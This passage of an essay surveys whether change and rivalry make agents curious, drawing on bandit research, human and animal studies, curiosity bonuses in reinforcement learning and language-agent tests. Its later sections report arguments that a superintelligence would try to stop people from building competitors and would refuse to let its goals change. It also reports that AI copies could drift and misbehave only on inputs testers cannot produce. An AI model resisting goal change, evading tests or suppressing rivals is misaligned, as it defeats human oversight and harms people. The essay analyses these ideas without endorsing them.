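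Thompson sampling chooses options only by their chance of being the best one now. It gives no weight to information, so whatever it learns is a by-product. It can still collect a lot of useless information, as it did when it kept tossing the coin that was almost always replaced. A person who did this might seem fascinated by that coin. Behaviour that passes the first test can therefore come from a rule that involves no interest in the answer.

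Keeping up with an opponent may require only monitoring, or it may require more. Li and Huang's poker program counted how often its opponent took each of a fixed list of actions, so it was monitoring. In OpenAI's game of hide-and-seek, a hider that only counted how often the seekers used ramps would have been unprepared when they began to ride on boxes. An agent facing an opponent that invents new tactics has to keep adding to what it looks for, so it forms new questions. On the other three tests it is still like the villager. It would lose interest if the opponent retired, and would willingly let someone else do the work.

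### Doing curiosity's work by calculation

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer an objection to their claim that a calculation can replace curiosity. In the objection, there is an odd-looking patch of dirt that nobody has any particular reason to think matters. Someone relying on a calculation would seemingly leave it alone, but a curious person digs and finds buried treasure.

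Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people have a sense of which oddities to investigate only because evolution favoured instincts that worked. People are very curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom and a little curious about a discoloured patch of ground, but they don't wonder each morning whether their hand is still attached. A different kind of mind could look at past cases where curiosity helped, recognise that information can prove useful for reasons nobody foresaw, and estimate how often each kind of oddity provides such information.

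Suppose that one odd patch in 2,000 hides something worth 1,000 minutes of work. Investigating an odd patch is then worth half a minute on average, so the agent should take a ten-second look at each one it passes but not spend ten minutes digging. It can do this without any idea of what a patch might contain or any interest in dirt.

They add that human curiosity is not a very good guide to valuable knowledge. For centuries people were satisfied with the story that an angry Thor threw lightning. Students who meet the real explanation often find the mathematics dull, although it is far more useful. An agent that calculated the value of knowledge could direct its attention to whatever proved valuable, and shift it as soon as the world changed. To such an agent, a pill that made discovery delightful would be like a pill that made people love opening car doors. People already open car doors when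 they want to get in, and the pill might leave them opening and closing the door without going anywhere.

This argument fits the recheck rule and the change detector well. Each is valuable because it informs a known decision, and an agent that also enjoyed looking would only make extra checks that don't help. The argument is harder to apply to the odd patch, because the calculation depends on a number that the agent may not have.

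If an agent has dug in 300 unusual patches and found nothing, the true rate of treasure might be one in 2,000, which would produce such a run of failures 86% of the time. But a rate of one in 100 would still produce it about 5% of the time, and the next patch would then be worth ten minutes of digging instead of half a minute. The agent can't tell from its record alone which rate is right, so it must also rely on a prior assumption about how often surprises matter. Human curiosity has such an assumption built in, taken from the lives of countless ancestors, and an agent without that drive still needs one. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, whose imagined mind learns from historical cases as well as its own, but that mind's calculation is reliable only to the extent that those cases are relevant.

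### When nobody can list the changes

The strongest argument that lasting vigilance must resemble curiosity starts from the fact that a changing world makes old cases less relevant. Monitoring requires a list of things to check, though the list can be long. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 detectors at once, each looking for a different change about as hard to spot as the shift in the textbook example. To keep false alarms as rare overall as with one detector, each must raise them about 1,000 times less often. By the formula for the delay, that adds only ln 1,000 / D, or about 14 readings. However, Wang and Xie warn that as the set of possible changes grows, a detector must either become more complex or perform worse. And no detector on the list is guaranteed to respond to a change that nobody thought to include, as when the readings began to alternate between 45 and 55.

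A rival makes the omissions more serious. If a guard can inspect only one of ten doors each night, and always picks the front door because burglars have only ever used that one, a burglar who notices will use another. The guard should therefore follow a mixed strategy and sometimes check doors that no burglar has ever used, which might look like idle wandering to an onlooker.

But an inventive burglar may come in through the roof, which is not on the guard's list of ten doors. To prepare for that, the guard has to walk around the building with no specific question in mind, notice that a tree has grown close to the wall, and work out what someone could do with it. The guard is then searching widely and forming a new model of the building, which is much of what curious people do. Because the burglar can keep inventing new ways in, the guard may have to keep exploring like this.

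Dubey and Griffiths's *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* helps explain how wide such a search should be. It considers an agent that will meet some things again and earn a reward each time it responds correctly. The agent can't learn about everything, so it should explore whatever makes its knowledge most useful. Whether that is something new or something it already half understands depends on what it is likely to meet again. If everything is equally likely to return, the agent gains most from studying what it knows least about. If familiar things are more likely to return, something it has met a few times may be a better choice than a novelty it will never see again. In a world whose past is a poor guide to its future, an agent's attention should therefore shift towards novelty.

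But Dubey and Griffiths assess all of this exploration by its later rewards. The guard, too, looks at the tree only because burglars exist. Without them, the guard could stop noticing trees, while a person who had become interested in trees would go on. On Haziza's definition, a desire for knowledge that serves only some other end isn't curiosity, however broad it is. Rivals that keep inventing give an agent a lasting reason to ask new questions, which a fixed detector can't ask, but not a reason to value the answers for themselves.

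Dubey and Griffiths propose that curiosity is how people approximate rational exploration. A person can't calculate the value of every possible discovery, but an urge to investigate lets them explore without doing so. Such a drive might therefore be the most efficient way for an agent with limited time and computing power to search widely. Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing a superintelligence, for which the calculation would be easier. Whether an agent needs the drive depends on what it can compute, how it learns, and how much its world changes.

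### When a drive pays, and whether it lasts

In a comment on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, the essayist Gwern listed conditions for a curiosity drive to be useful. The environment must be too unpredictable for evolution to supply the answers in advance, but not so unpredictable that information is worthless. The creature must be able to benefit from what it learns, which is why plants are never curious and grazing animals are not very curious. It must also be able to remember, and live long enough for learning to be worthwhile. If any of these conditions fails, the drive isn't useful and doesn't emerge.

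Gwern's conditions for a curiosity drive mostly match those under which change keeps information valuable, but Gwern adds that the individual must need to find things out for itself. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy a trained cat's brain into it. A robot cat could start with the skills of every robot cat before it and adjust to its new body within minutes, so it wouldn't need to play. A group of robots could also divide up exploration through something like Thompson sampling. Each robot would draw one hypothesis about the world and act on it until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the shared model would then learn from the result. The group would explore well even though no robot questioned its own hypothesis. Lasting change therefore doesn't guarantee a curiosity drive, even where it guarantees exploration.

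Another commenter on Soares's post expects powerful artificial minds to have curiosity drives anyway, unless their makers work to prevent it. A superintelligence could plan its investigations without such a drive, but it would start as a less capable learner. A learner that can't yet plan well benefits from an extra reward for discovery, because it can then practise and improve before it earns rewards from its main task. If so, the drive could appear early, when it is useful, and remain after the agent no longer needs it.

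Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own instincts and desires about information, though probably ones unlike human curiosity. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* describes how such a desire could spread in people. When investigating a topic proves rewarding, the topic and the actions that led to the reward become attractive in themselves, so curiosity that began with faces and toys can extend to the origins of the universe. Other drives also persist when they no longer serve their original purpose. One commenter understands why the fear of death evolved and still prefers not to die, even if dying would leave many descendants.

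Yudkowsky and Soares think that an agent with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation once it could. That is plausible if the drive is only a tool, because wasted investigation would leave the agent with less of the other things it wants, but less plausible if the agent has come to value discovery for its own sake. They imagine a machine that cares only about making titanium cubes and refuses to become one that seeks happiness, because there would then be fewer cubes. Similarly, an agent that valued discovery would refuse to stop valuing it, because it would then discover less. They allow for this by limiting their prediction to agents that don't already prefer to seek knowledge in an emotional way.

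Change and rivalry could help produce real curiosity by rewarding exploration while an agent's motives are still forming. Once formed, the curiosity would no longer depend on change or rivalry. If the world stopped changing and the rivals disappeared, an agent that had only been monitoring would settle into repetition, but one that had come to value discovery would keep looking for something new.

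## What people, animals and trained agents do when the world changes

A changing world might make agents more curious about everything, including things that have no bearing on their choices, or it might only make them pay closer attention to whatever is changing and ignore the rest. Experiments on people, animals and artificial agents help to show which of these happens, though most of the researchers were studying other questions.

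### How people learn when the odds keep shifting

*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which 18 people repeatedly bet on a blue or a green rectangle. Blue won 75% of the time for 120 trials. For another 170 trials, the odds switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the changeable phase first.

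From each person's bets, the researchers estimated a *learning rate*, the fraction of the gap between expectation and outcome that the person closes after each result. Suppose someone puts the chance of blue at 50% and then sees blue win. With a learning rate of 0.1 they raise their estimate to 55%, and with 0.5 they raise it to 75%. People learned faster in the changeable phase (t(17) = 2.91, P < 0.005), and their learning rates were close to those of an ideal statistical learner given the same task.

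Learning rates can be much higher when the environment is more volatile. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, they averaged 0.39 when nothing changed, 0.55 at low volatility and 0.75 at high volatility. But *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* calls the evidence mixed, because some experiments have found slower learning in more changeable conditions.

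People can also adjust how fast they learn from wins and losses separately. *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards* describes a task in which wins and losses could be changeable or stable independently of each other. People learned faster from whichever was more changeable, whereas general alertness would have raised both learning rates together.

A result can be surprising even when nothing has changed. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) distinguishes *volatility*, real movement in an option's average payoff, from *stochasticity*, random scatter around that average. The best learning rate depends on the ratio between them. By the standard formula for a drifting average, it is about 0.10 if the variance of the scatter is 100 times the variance of the drift from one trial to the next. Multiplying the drift variance by ten raises the rate to 0.27, and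 then multiplying the scatter variance by ten brings it back to 0.10.

People seem to adjust correctly to volatility but not to noise. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, participants learned faster when volatility was high, but noise did not slow their learning overall. When volatility was low, noise even made them learn faster, as if they had mistaken it for change, a mistake that keeps people reacting when nothing has changed.

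### Whether people explore what they don't know

The coloured-rectangle experiment shows how people use information but not whether they seek it, because either bet would have told them which colour won. Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006) studied exploration in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans* by giving 14 people four slot machines whose average payoffs drifted independently. A player could learn what a machine was paying only by playing it. Eleven of the 14 said afterwards that they had sometimes tried different machines to see which paid best. By the researchers' classification, players chose a machine other than the one that looked best in 1,515 of 4,161 decisions, or 36%.

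Exploration like this may be directed or random. A directed explorer gives uncertain options a bonus, as the Gittins index does. A random explorer chooses somewhat unpredictably, especially when options look about equally good. Daw and colleagues fitted models of both kinds and found no evidence of a bonus.

Later experiments gave different results. In *Uncertainty and Exploration in a Restless Bandit Problem*, Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis (2015) found that a substantial number of participants took into account each option's probability of being the best, as Thompson sampling does. Uncertainty affects such choices because an option that looked poor some time ago may since have become the best.

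Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 31 people who played 300 rounds of the slot-machine game in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*. They estimated that players valued each point of uncertainty about a machine's average (measured as a standard deviation) at roughly 0.9 points of expected payoff. Players also favoured the machine they had just used, as if it paid about five points more than it did.

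This habit of repeating choices may explain the disagreement. The machine a player has just used is usually the one they know best, so a preference for repeating looks like a dislike of uncertainty. In a model with no separate term for habit, like those of Daw and colleagues, that preference can cancel out an attraction to uncertainty. *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration* also reports positive bonuses for uncertainty in a more complicated task, though its model comparisons did not always favour including one.

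People can be uncertain about an option because they have rarely tried it, or because it may have changed since they did. *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More* separates these two reasons by reanalysing a game with six options, whose odds jumped without warning. Each option's colour showed players whether its odds were among those that jumped more often, as *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* explains. Players tended to avoid options they knew little about but were drawn to those that had probably just changed, which is closer to checking for changes than to an interest in the unknown.

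A false belief that the world is changing can make people gather more information. *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation* describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards in which people chose each turn whether to observe which option was paying or bet on one. Those who wrongly believed that the better option switched over time observed more often, and so gave up more chances to win.

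Piray proves that the bonus an option should get never falls as volatility rises and never rises as noise increases. The recheck model can give a different result because its good payoff never exceeds 1. In Piray's model, payoffs can drift any distance, so faster drift also makes large gains more likely. Piray knows of no experiment that has tested whether people explore more when volatility rises and less when noise rises.

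### Boredom, and paying for useless answers

Geana (2015), in *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration*, put people in a position much like that of Yudkowsky's paperclip machine. Players predicted numbers between 0 and 100 and earned more points the closer they came. In some games the numbers clustered around a fixed average, which players could learn. In others every number was equally likely, so players could learn nothing useful beyond that fact. In the rest, the screen showed each number in advance, and players only had to copy it.

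Players rated their boredom as they played. The average rating was 41 in the learnable games, 63 in the random ones and 80 in the games that gave the answers away. Across all the games, players were less bored when the accuracy of their predictions was changing more.

In a second experiment, 24 players could quit a game at any time and start another of unknown type. The session lasted about 50 minutes whatever they did, so the most profitable plan was to keep quitting games until they found one that showed them the answers, then stay for all 100 trials. Nobody did this. People stayed longest in the learnable games and were most likely to quit after a single trial when the game showed them the answers. Geana estimates that this cost each player $1 to $2.

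The paperclip machine would have stayed and copied numbers. These players gave up money to play where they could learn, although each game had its own pattern and what they learned in one was of little use in the next. Geana argues that boredom is useful more generally, because people who leave an uninformative task early can learn more about their surroundings as a whole. The players may also have found copying numbers tedious, and the experiment can't separate that from a wish to learn.

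Boredom also depended on what else was available. In a third experiment, 40 students played a game with two options. Those who knew they would watch a YouTube video afterwards found the game more boring than those who knew they would have to count the words in an article on mathematical typography. Players who were more bored explored more, but only in games long enough for them to use what they found.

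*Boredom and curiosity*, a review, describes boredom as an urge to leave uninformative surroundings with no particular target, and curiosity as an urge to fill specific gaps in knowledge. On this account, people should be less bored in a world that keeps changing in ways they can learn about. Their broad search for something new should be strongest when their surroundings no longer offer anything new.

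People will pay for information they can't use. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016), 80 participants across two experiments could pay to find out early whether they had won a lottery. Knowing sooner could not affect the result, but people gave up considerable amounts of money for it. The researchers attributed this to a dislike of remaining uncertain. The lottery worked the same way throughout, so this desire to know did not depend on the world changing.

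People also sometimes choose a new option when they have reason to expect a worse payoff. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* describes an experiment by Samuel Gershman and Yael Niv in which people chose between a familiar option that paid off half the time and an untried one that their experience suggested would pay off only 20% of the time. They chose the untried option in more than 40% of trials.

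Few studies examine change and curiosity together. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* comes closest. In its experiment, people explored freely, with no rewards and hardly any instructions, while the researchers varied how noisy and how changeable the options were. Someone who wants to improve their predictions should leave anything they have stopped learning from, while someone who wants novelty should move to whatever looks least familiar. Both motives mattered, but neither is a motive for checking information before a decision, because participants had no decision to get right.

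### Animals with something to watch for

Wild birds recheck food sources, as pigeons and bumblebees do in the laboratory. Van Overveld and Matthysen (2013), in *Personality and Information Gathering in Free-Ranging Great Tits*, fitted 278 birds with identity chips and recorded their visits to peanut feeders. They then emptied the feeders for eight days in summer and four in winter. Birds came back to check, mostly on the first day, and those that checked more often were more likely to discover that the food had returned. Where a bird lived may partly explain this link, since a bird that was often nearby would both check more and find the food sooner.

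The researchers had earlier released each bird into an unfamiliar room with five artificial trees and counted its movements for two minutes. In summer, the young birds that explored this room fastest visited the empty feeders least, but in winter there was no such link. An animal's readiness to explore a new place therefore poorly predicts how often it will recheck a familiar one.

If vigilance is a response to threat, animals should lose it where the threat is absent. In *Island Tameness*, Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014) compared how close a person could get to lizards of 66 species before they fled. Island lizards let people come closer than mainland lizards did, and closer still on islands further from the mainland.

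Blumstein and Daniel (2005) found in *The Loss of Anti-Predator Behaviour Following Isolation on Islands* that island kangaroos and wallabies spent more time feeding and less time looking around than those on the mainland. But they found no evidence that mainland animals were quicker to flee, or that the absence of all predators had made the island animals less vigilant. Islands also differ from the mainland in food and crowding, and their animals may descend from a few unusual founders.

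In *Recolonizing Carnivores and Naïve Prey*, Berger, Swenson and Persson (2001) studied moose near Yellowstone, where wolves had been absent for decades. Mothers that lost young to the returning wolves learned to monitor for that particular danger, becoming highly sensitive to wolf howls.

Exploration may instead increase when threat is low. In *The Significance of Ecological Factors for Exploration and Neophobia in Parrots*, Mettke-Hofmann, Winkler and Leisler (2002) gave captive parrots of 61 species unfamiliar objects. Species from complex habitats such as forest edges were among the quickest to investigate, and island species were among those that explored the longest. An island parrot with few predators risks little by spending time on a strange object.

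But comparisons between species can't show that a habitat made its inhabitants curious. Birds that were already exploratory may have been better at colonising islands. A forest edge offers many kinds of food, but its food supply doesn't necessarily change faster than a grassland's. A parrot that walks up to a strange object may be looking for food, or may just be hard to frighten. To find out whether change itself makes birds curious, an experimenter would need to raise similar birds in stable and changing surroundings, then offer both groups objects unrelated to the changes.

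### Machines that seek surprise

The designer of an artificial agent can choose its drive to explore and observe the effect. The drive is usually a bonus added to the agent's rewards from its main task. A *novelty bonus* rewards the agent for reaching situations it has rarely met. If the bonus is 1/√n on the nth visit to a situation, the agent receives 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. In an unchanging world with a limited number of situations, the bonus gradually disappears, and so does exploration.

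A *surprise bonus* rewards an agent for its own prediction errors, so it draws the agent to things it can never learn to predict as well as things it hasn't learned yet. Suppose the bonus is the squared error of the agent's forecast. The best forecast for a fair coin toss, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, is one half, so every toss gives a bonus of 0.25 however many the agent has seen. The bonus from a pattern it can learn shrinks as its forecasts improve, so eventually the agent gets a larger bonus from watching the coin.

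Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*, after a screen that shows endless static. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put such a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel. With the television there, the agent learned to reach the goal much more slowly. Like Thompson sampling in the two-coin game, such an agent can keep gathering information forever, even though it has no value.

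In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for improvement in its predictions instead of for error. The agent then gets no reward for watching the coin, because its error stays at 0.25. If it learns a pattern and its error falls from 0.25 to 0.05, it gets a total reward of 0.20 and then nothing more. The agent therefore moves on from what it has mastered and from what it can't learn. In practice, it has to judge its progress from noisy results, so it may watch the television for some time before it gives up.

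In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) rewarded a robot on a play mat for learning progress, and it moved on to harder activities as it mastered easier ones. People may behave similarly. In *Humans Monitor Learning Progress in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let people choose freely among several learning activities, including one that nobody could learn. The models that best predicted their choices included a term for learning progress.

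Change affects this drive differently from the others. When a new learnable pattern replaces an old one, the agent's error jumps and it can earn the reward again by learning the new pattern. A world that kept producing learnable patterns would keep such an agent exploring forever, even if none of the patterns mattered to its main task. Its behaviour would come close to boredom in Yudkowsky's sense, but only because a designer chose to reward learning. An agent without this reward would have no reason to look at new patterns that didn't affect its task.

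Constant change can also make an agent less able to learn. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, roughly the accuracy of a much simpler linear model. The networks kept learning when the researchers continually reset a few of their least-used units. Without a remedy like this, an agent may become less and less able to learn from new information, even when it still has plenty to gain from it.

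### Language models that hedge or lock in

A language model adapts mainly through the text it is processing, while its weights, the network's internal settings, normally stay fixed during use. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts an agent built on such a model as a continual learner if experience updates either its weights or a lasting record outside them. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) adds that a fixed model reasoning over temporary text does not qualify. Most tests of language models in changing tasks use fixed models and temporary text, so they measure adaptation within a session.

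Zhang and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek that were current in early 2025 on the drifting slot machines, with 15 runs for each version. The models tended to commit too early. They typically chose the machine with the best record most often around round 50, and began to adjust only after a lot of evidence that the payoffs were changing. A standard algorithm designed for fixed payoffs showed a similar early peak, while people explored at a steadier rate. The models explored a good deal at random but hardly ever chose a machine because its payoff was uncertain. Letting them reason before choosing brought the total losses of the best models close to those of people, but did not lead them to explore uncertain machines effectively.

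The results depend heavily on the task. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), the best models accurately and consistently sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed without notice. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports sessions in which a model, after one error, switched to a new set of answers, including some it had not yet been able to test. The researchers selected these sessions by the model's accuracy just after its first error, so the sessions show that such rapid switching can happen but not how reliably it does.

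Small models, including some built to make quick decisions, do worse. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested seven open models of up to about eight billion parameters. In a bandit task with changing rewards, they chose the better option in 49% to 69% of trials, where guessing would be right half the time. In a planning game, a model could reveal the payoffs along different routes for free before the program picked the route that looked best. Four of the seven stopped without looking at anything in all 23,750 rounds and earned nothing. Another revealed nearly everything and earned 17.40 points per round, close to the 17.55 available from looking everywhere. The option to stop always came first in the list, so the four may have been favouring the first option rather than refusing free information.

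Agents that use software tools also have to deal with change, because a tool that worked yesterday may fail today. *Hell or High Water* (2025) found that language agents could not reliably find a backup plan, even when they received an explicit error message that a function was unavailable. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested four newer models in more detail. Each agent handled scheduling requests for 90 turns, with three groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group could change without warning.

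DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to commit early to one group, and when that group stopped working, it often failed to find the new one that worked. GPT-5.5 hedged by calling several groups in the same turn. When the group that worked changed to one that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 still completed the job in 87% of turns, compared with 66% for DeepSeek and 39% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Ye's main measure of accuracy takes the share of calls that went to the working group after each change and multiplies these shares. An agent that always called both the working group and one other would score only 0.25 after two changes, even if it completed every job. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14, but a short instruction to reuse whatever worked last and switch after a failure raised its score to 0.86. The instruction also raised DeepSeek's score from 0.38 to 0.74 but barely helped the two weaker models. The same rule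 recovered most of the lost reward when two options swapped win rates.

Hedging made sense in this test because extra calls did not count against a completed job. GPT-5.5's extra calls look more like hedging than interest in the other tools, because one instruction removed most of them, although an obedient agent might also suppress an interest when told to. Whenever the working group changed, the old one began to fail, so an agent could notice the change just by carrying on. Changes in the world often come without that warning. To find out whether an agent would recheck a tool it had given up on, a tester would have to keep the current tool working and improve the abandoned one.

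Agents with lasting memories have a further problem, because their notes go out of date. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, argues that a convincing test should compare ways of keeping memories and show when old memories mislead an agent. An agent that saves a note about which tool works, and trusts that note in every later session, could stay locked into that tool for much longer than 90 turns.

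## Whether a very powerful agent would still face change and rivals

The models so far all treat change and opponents as things the agent has to live with, as when a pigeon can't stop its feeder from changing or a trader can't stop other traders from learning. A superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than people at almost everything, might be able to prevent some of them. If it has also discovered all the science and technology it can use, the value of further information depends on what can still change and on whether watching those changes takes fewer resources than stopping them.

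### What could still change

Natural processes would still surprise a very powerful agent. The weather is chaotic, for example, and if forecast errors double every two days, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days. *Until the stars burn out*, an essay on how long a powerful AI could hold the universe in one state, argues that even a technologically mature superintelligence would face some risks it can't predict. The agent would need new measurements for as long as the weather, or a nearby star, could affect its plans. But this is monitoring, because it would interpret the measurements with physics it already knew.

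The agent's own hardware would also change, through random faults. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines how an institution run by artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly all the work people do, could keep the same goals for a very long time. One requirement is reliable memory. In a comment on the work, Finnveden assumes a failure rate of 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day, which gives a single bit a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. If the computer instead kept three copies of each bit and reset them to the majority value once a day, the bit would be lost only if two copies failed on the same day. The chance of that happening in a billion years is about one in four billion, even if the daily check is never improved.

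Copies of the agent could also come to want different things, even if they store everything perfectly. They have to learn about the world to act in it, and learning might shift their goals, especially if a goal depends on concepts whose meaning changes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting copies often and having less-experienced copies supervise those that have learned more. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies, give each the same evidence in a different order, and see whether they agree. These tests could miss some drift, because a copy might misbehave only when it sees something the testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody knows how to factorise. The agent may therefore need new kinds of tests as its copies learn, and it can't find those just by keeping its readings up to date.

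The agent's own actions surprise it mainly when it is doing something new. A new kind of machine may fail in a new way, and Finnveden and colleagues mention the extreme case of a physics experiment that accidentally makes the vacuum of space collapse. The agent can avoid such surprises by repeating what it has done before. If it builds the same thing in galaxy after galaxy, it soon knows what to expect, though it may still need to check for wear and side effects.

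Distant civilisations are harder to control, and news of them is very old. 80,000 Hours' *War in space* gives the example of a laser fired at the Milky Way from Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away. The attacker sees its targets where they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a star, whose path is predictable, but it would probably miss a fleet that had deliberately changed course even slightly. Watching Andromeda would give the defender no warning, because the first light to arrive from the shot is the beam itself. Moving at random would help a great deal, much as a minimax player in matching pennies is safe without knowing anything about the opponent.

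Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) describes a different problem for invasion ships. They have to slow down when they arrive and can't count on finding equipment there to help, so they must carry braking fuel, which the attacker must also accelerate at the start. If braking takes nine tonnes of fuel per tonne of ship, the attacker has to launch ten tonnes for every tonne that arrives. This favours the defender, though a structure too large to dodge would still be an easy target.

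Nearby rivals are the most likely source of a lasting need for new understanding, because they can invent tactics, as the teams did in hide-and-seek. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that in a world of several superintelligences, a defender might have to keep making discoveries. If they all had every useful technology, only strategy would be left to discover. They might eventually solve the contest, as computers essentially solved limit hold'em poker, and then play an equilibrium that requires no study of the opponent. But their contest would be vastly larger than a card game, and each would have to account for the others' reasoning, so it isn't clear that they would ever finish solving it.

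### Watching or removing

The main objection to information having lasting value is that a strong agent doesn't need to monitor a source of change that it can eliminate. For example, a farmer who keeps losing seed to a flooding river can build a dam instead of studying the river every spring.

Suppose watching a threat costs 1 unit per period, starting now, and the agent's discount factor is 0.99. The present value of watching forever is

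1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

If removing the threat protects the agent equally well, removal is worthwhile whenever it costs less than 100. With a discount factor of 0.999, the limit rises to 1,000. Patience therefore favours removing the threat permanently, which makes looking unnecessary, whereas in the recheck model it kept the agent looking. An agent that expected an endless future and didn't discount it would accept any finite cost to remove the threat.

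In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would prefer to share the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible, ideally none, because each would take resources it could use. They therefore expect it to try to stop people from building competitors, or else to become so strong that no later superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it. They add that becoming that strong may be impossible if some attacks always take resources to defend against.

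Removal also has drawbacks that the simple comparison leaves out. In the table, removing the threat costs 70 and the discount factor is still 0.99.

| Plan | Present value of its cost |
|---|---|
| Watch forever at 1 per period | 100 |
| Remove the threat, with certain success | 70 |
| Remove it, then check forever at 0.1 per period | 80 |
| Try to remove it with a 60% chance of success, and watch forever if that fails | 110 |
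| Remove it, with a 1% chance of starting a war that costs 5,000 | 120 |
| Make a treaty that costs 30 in concessions and 0.2 per period in inspections | 50 |

The figures are invented, but they show how easily the best plan can change. Either a modest chance of failure or a small chance of disaster makes removal a worse choice than watching. The treaty is the best plan under these figures, but it works only if the agent keeps inspecting.

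Even after an agent successfully removes a threat, it has to confirm that the threat is gone. If the threat can never return, each clean check makes the agent more confident, and it can check less and less often, as in an unchanging world. But if someone could always build a new version of the threat, the agent has reason to keep checking at a steady rate. Information then has perpetual value in the strong sense, although the checks may take only a tenth of the resources that full surveillance took.

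An agent can also keep its own mind from changing by refusing to learn. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution so worried about goal drift that it avoids any argument that seems to alter its systems' goals. It could build weak AI systems to recognise such arguments and keep everyone else from seeing them. It could even halt all technological progress to avoid dilemmas it hadn't already considered.

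This institution would turn down free information. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the agent's goals will stay the same after it looks at the information. An agent that expects an argument to change its goals has to treat its better-informed successor almost as a rival, and may be willing to give something up to keep that successor from existing. By avoiding the argument, it also loses whatever it could have learned from it, and a rival that kept learning might overtake it.

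### One power or several

In philosophy, a *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, writes that it could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies or aliens within reach. Several singletons could exist in regions too far apart to affect one another.

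By definition, a singleton has already dealt with its rivals, but it would still have to watch for challenges from within. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be permanently stable if surveillance and other security technologies could prevent such challenges. That surveillance would have to continue indefinitely. Many governments have fallen because soldiers or officials joined a coup or let it happen. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a government could reduce this danger by giving those jobs to AI systems that shared its goals. It would then no longer depend on people who might turn against it, but it would still have to make sure that the systems' goals hadn't drifted.

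A singleton, a world with only one power at the top, also loses a source of information because it has no neighbours to learn from. If one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its neighbours may overtake it, its people may leave, and reformers can point to places that do better. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might therefore keep a variety of societies within it. He adds that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity if that served its goals. Such an agent could make its world uniform but would keep producing change because the results were useful to it.

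Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, identifies three things that could stop competition among several powers: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a defensive advantage so large that each power can ignore the others. If none of these arises, he finds it hard to see what would stop competition from taking the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the historical example of early farmers, who were less healthy than hunter-gatherers but tended to win fights over territory because their land fed more people. If each of the three had a 50% chance of arising when the ones before it had failed, the chance of getting none of them would be 12.5%.

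But competition can last without producing anything new to learn. Assadi points out that rapid technological change prevents any one set of practices from taking over, because what works best keeps changing. If technology stopped advancing, competition would have time to eliminate all but the most effective practices, which might then stay dominant indefinitely. Rival powers would then know what to expect from one another. They would still have to count one another's ships and inspect one another's factories, but they would be measuring things they already understood.

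### Does competition select for inquiry?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, makes a much stronger claim for competition. Lumpenspace argues against one version of the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence. He or she accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but doubts that realistic training, self-improvement and competition would produce one.

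According to lumpenspace, a superintelligence that wants only paperclips would be at a disadvantage against agents that aim directly at greater intelligence and more options. It has to work out what counts as a paperclip each time its understanding of physics changes, and to reject changes to itself that would make it more effective but less devoted to paperclips. Over time, selection would favour the agents that have to do neither, and intelligence and options would come to be pursued for their own sake. People provide some evidence for this, since the urge that once led them to explore the next valley now leads them to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

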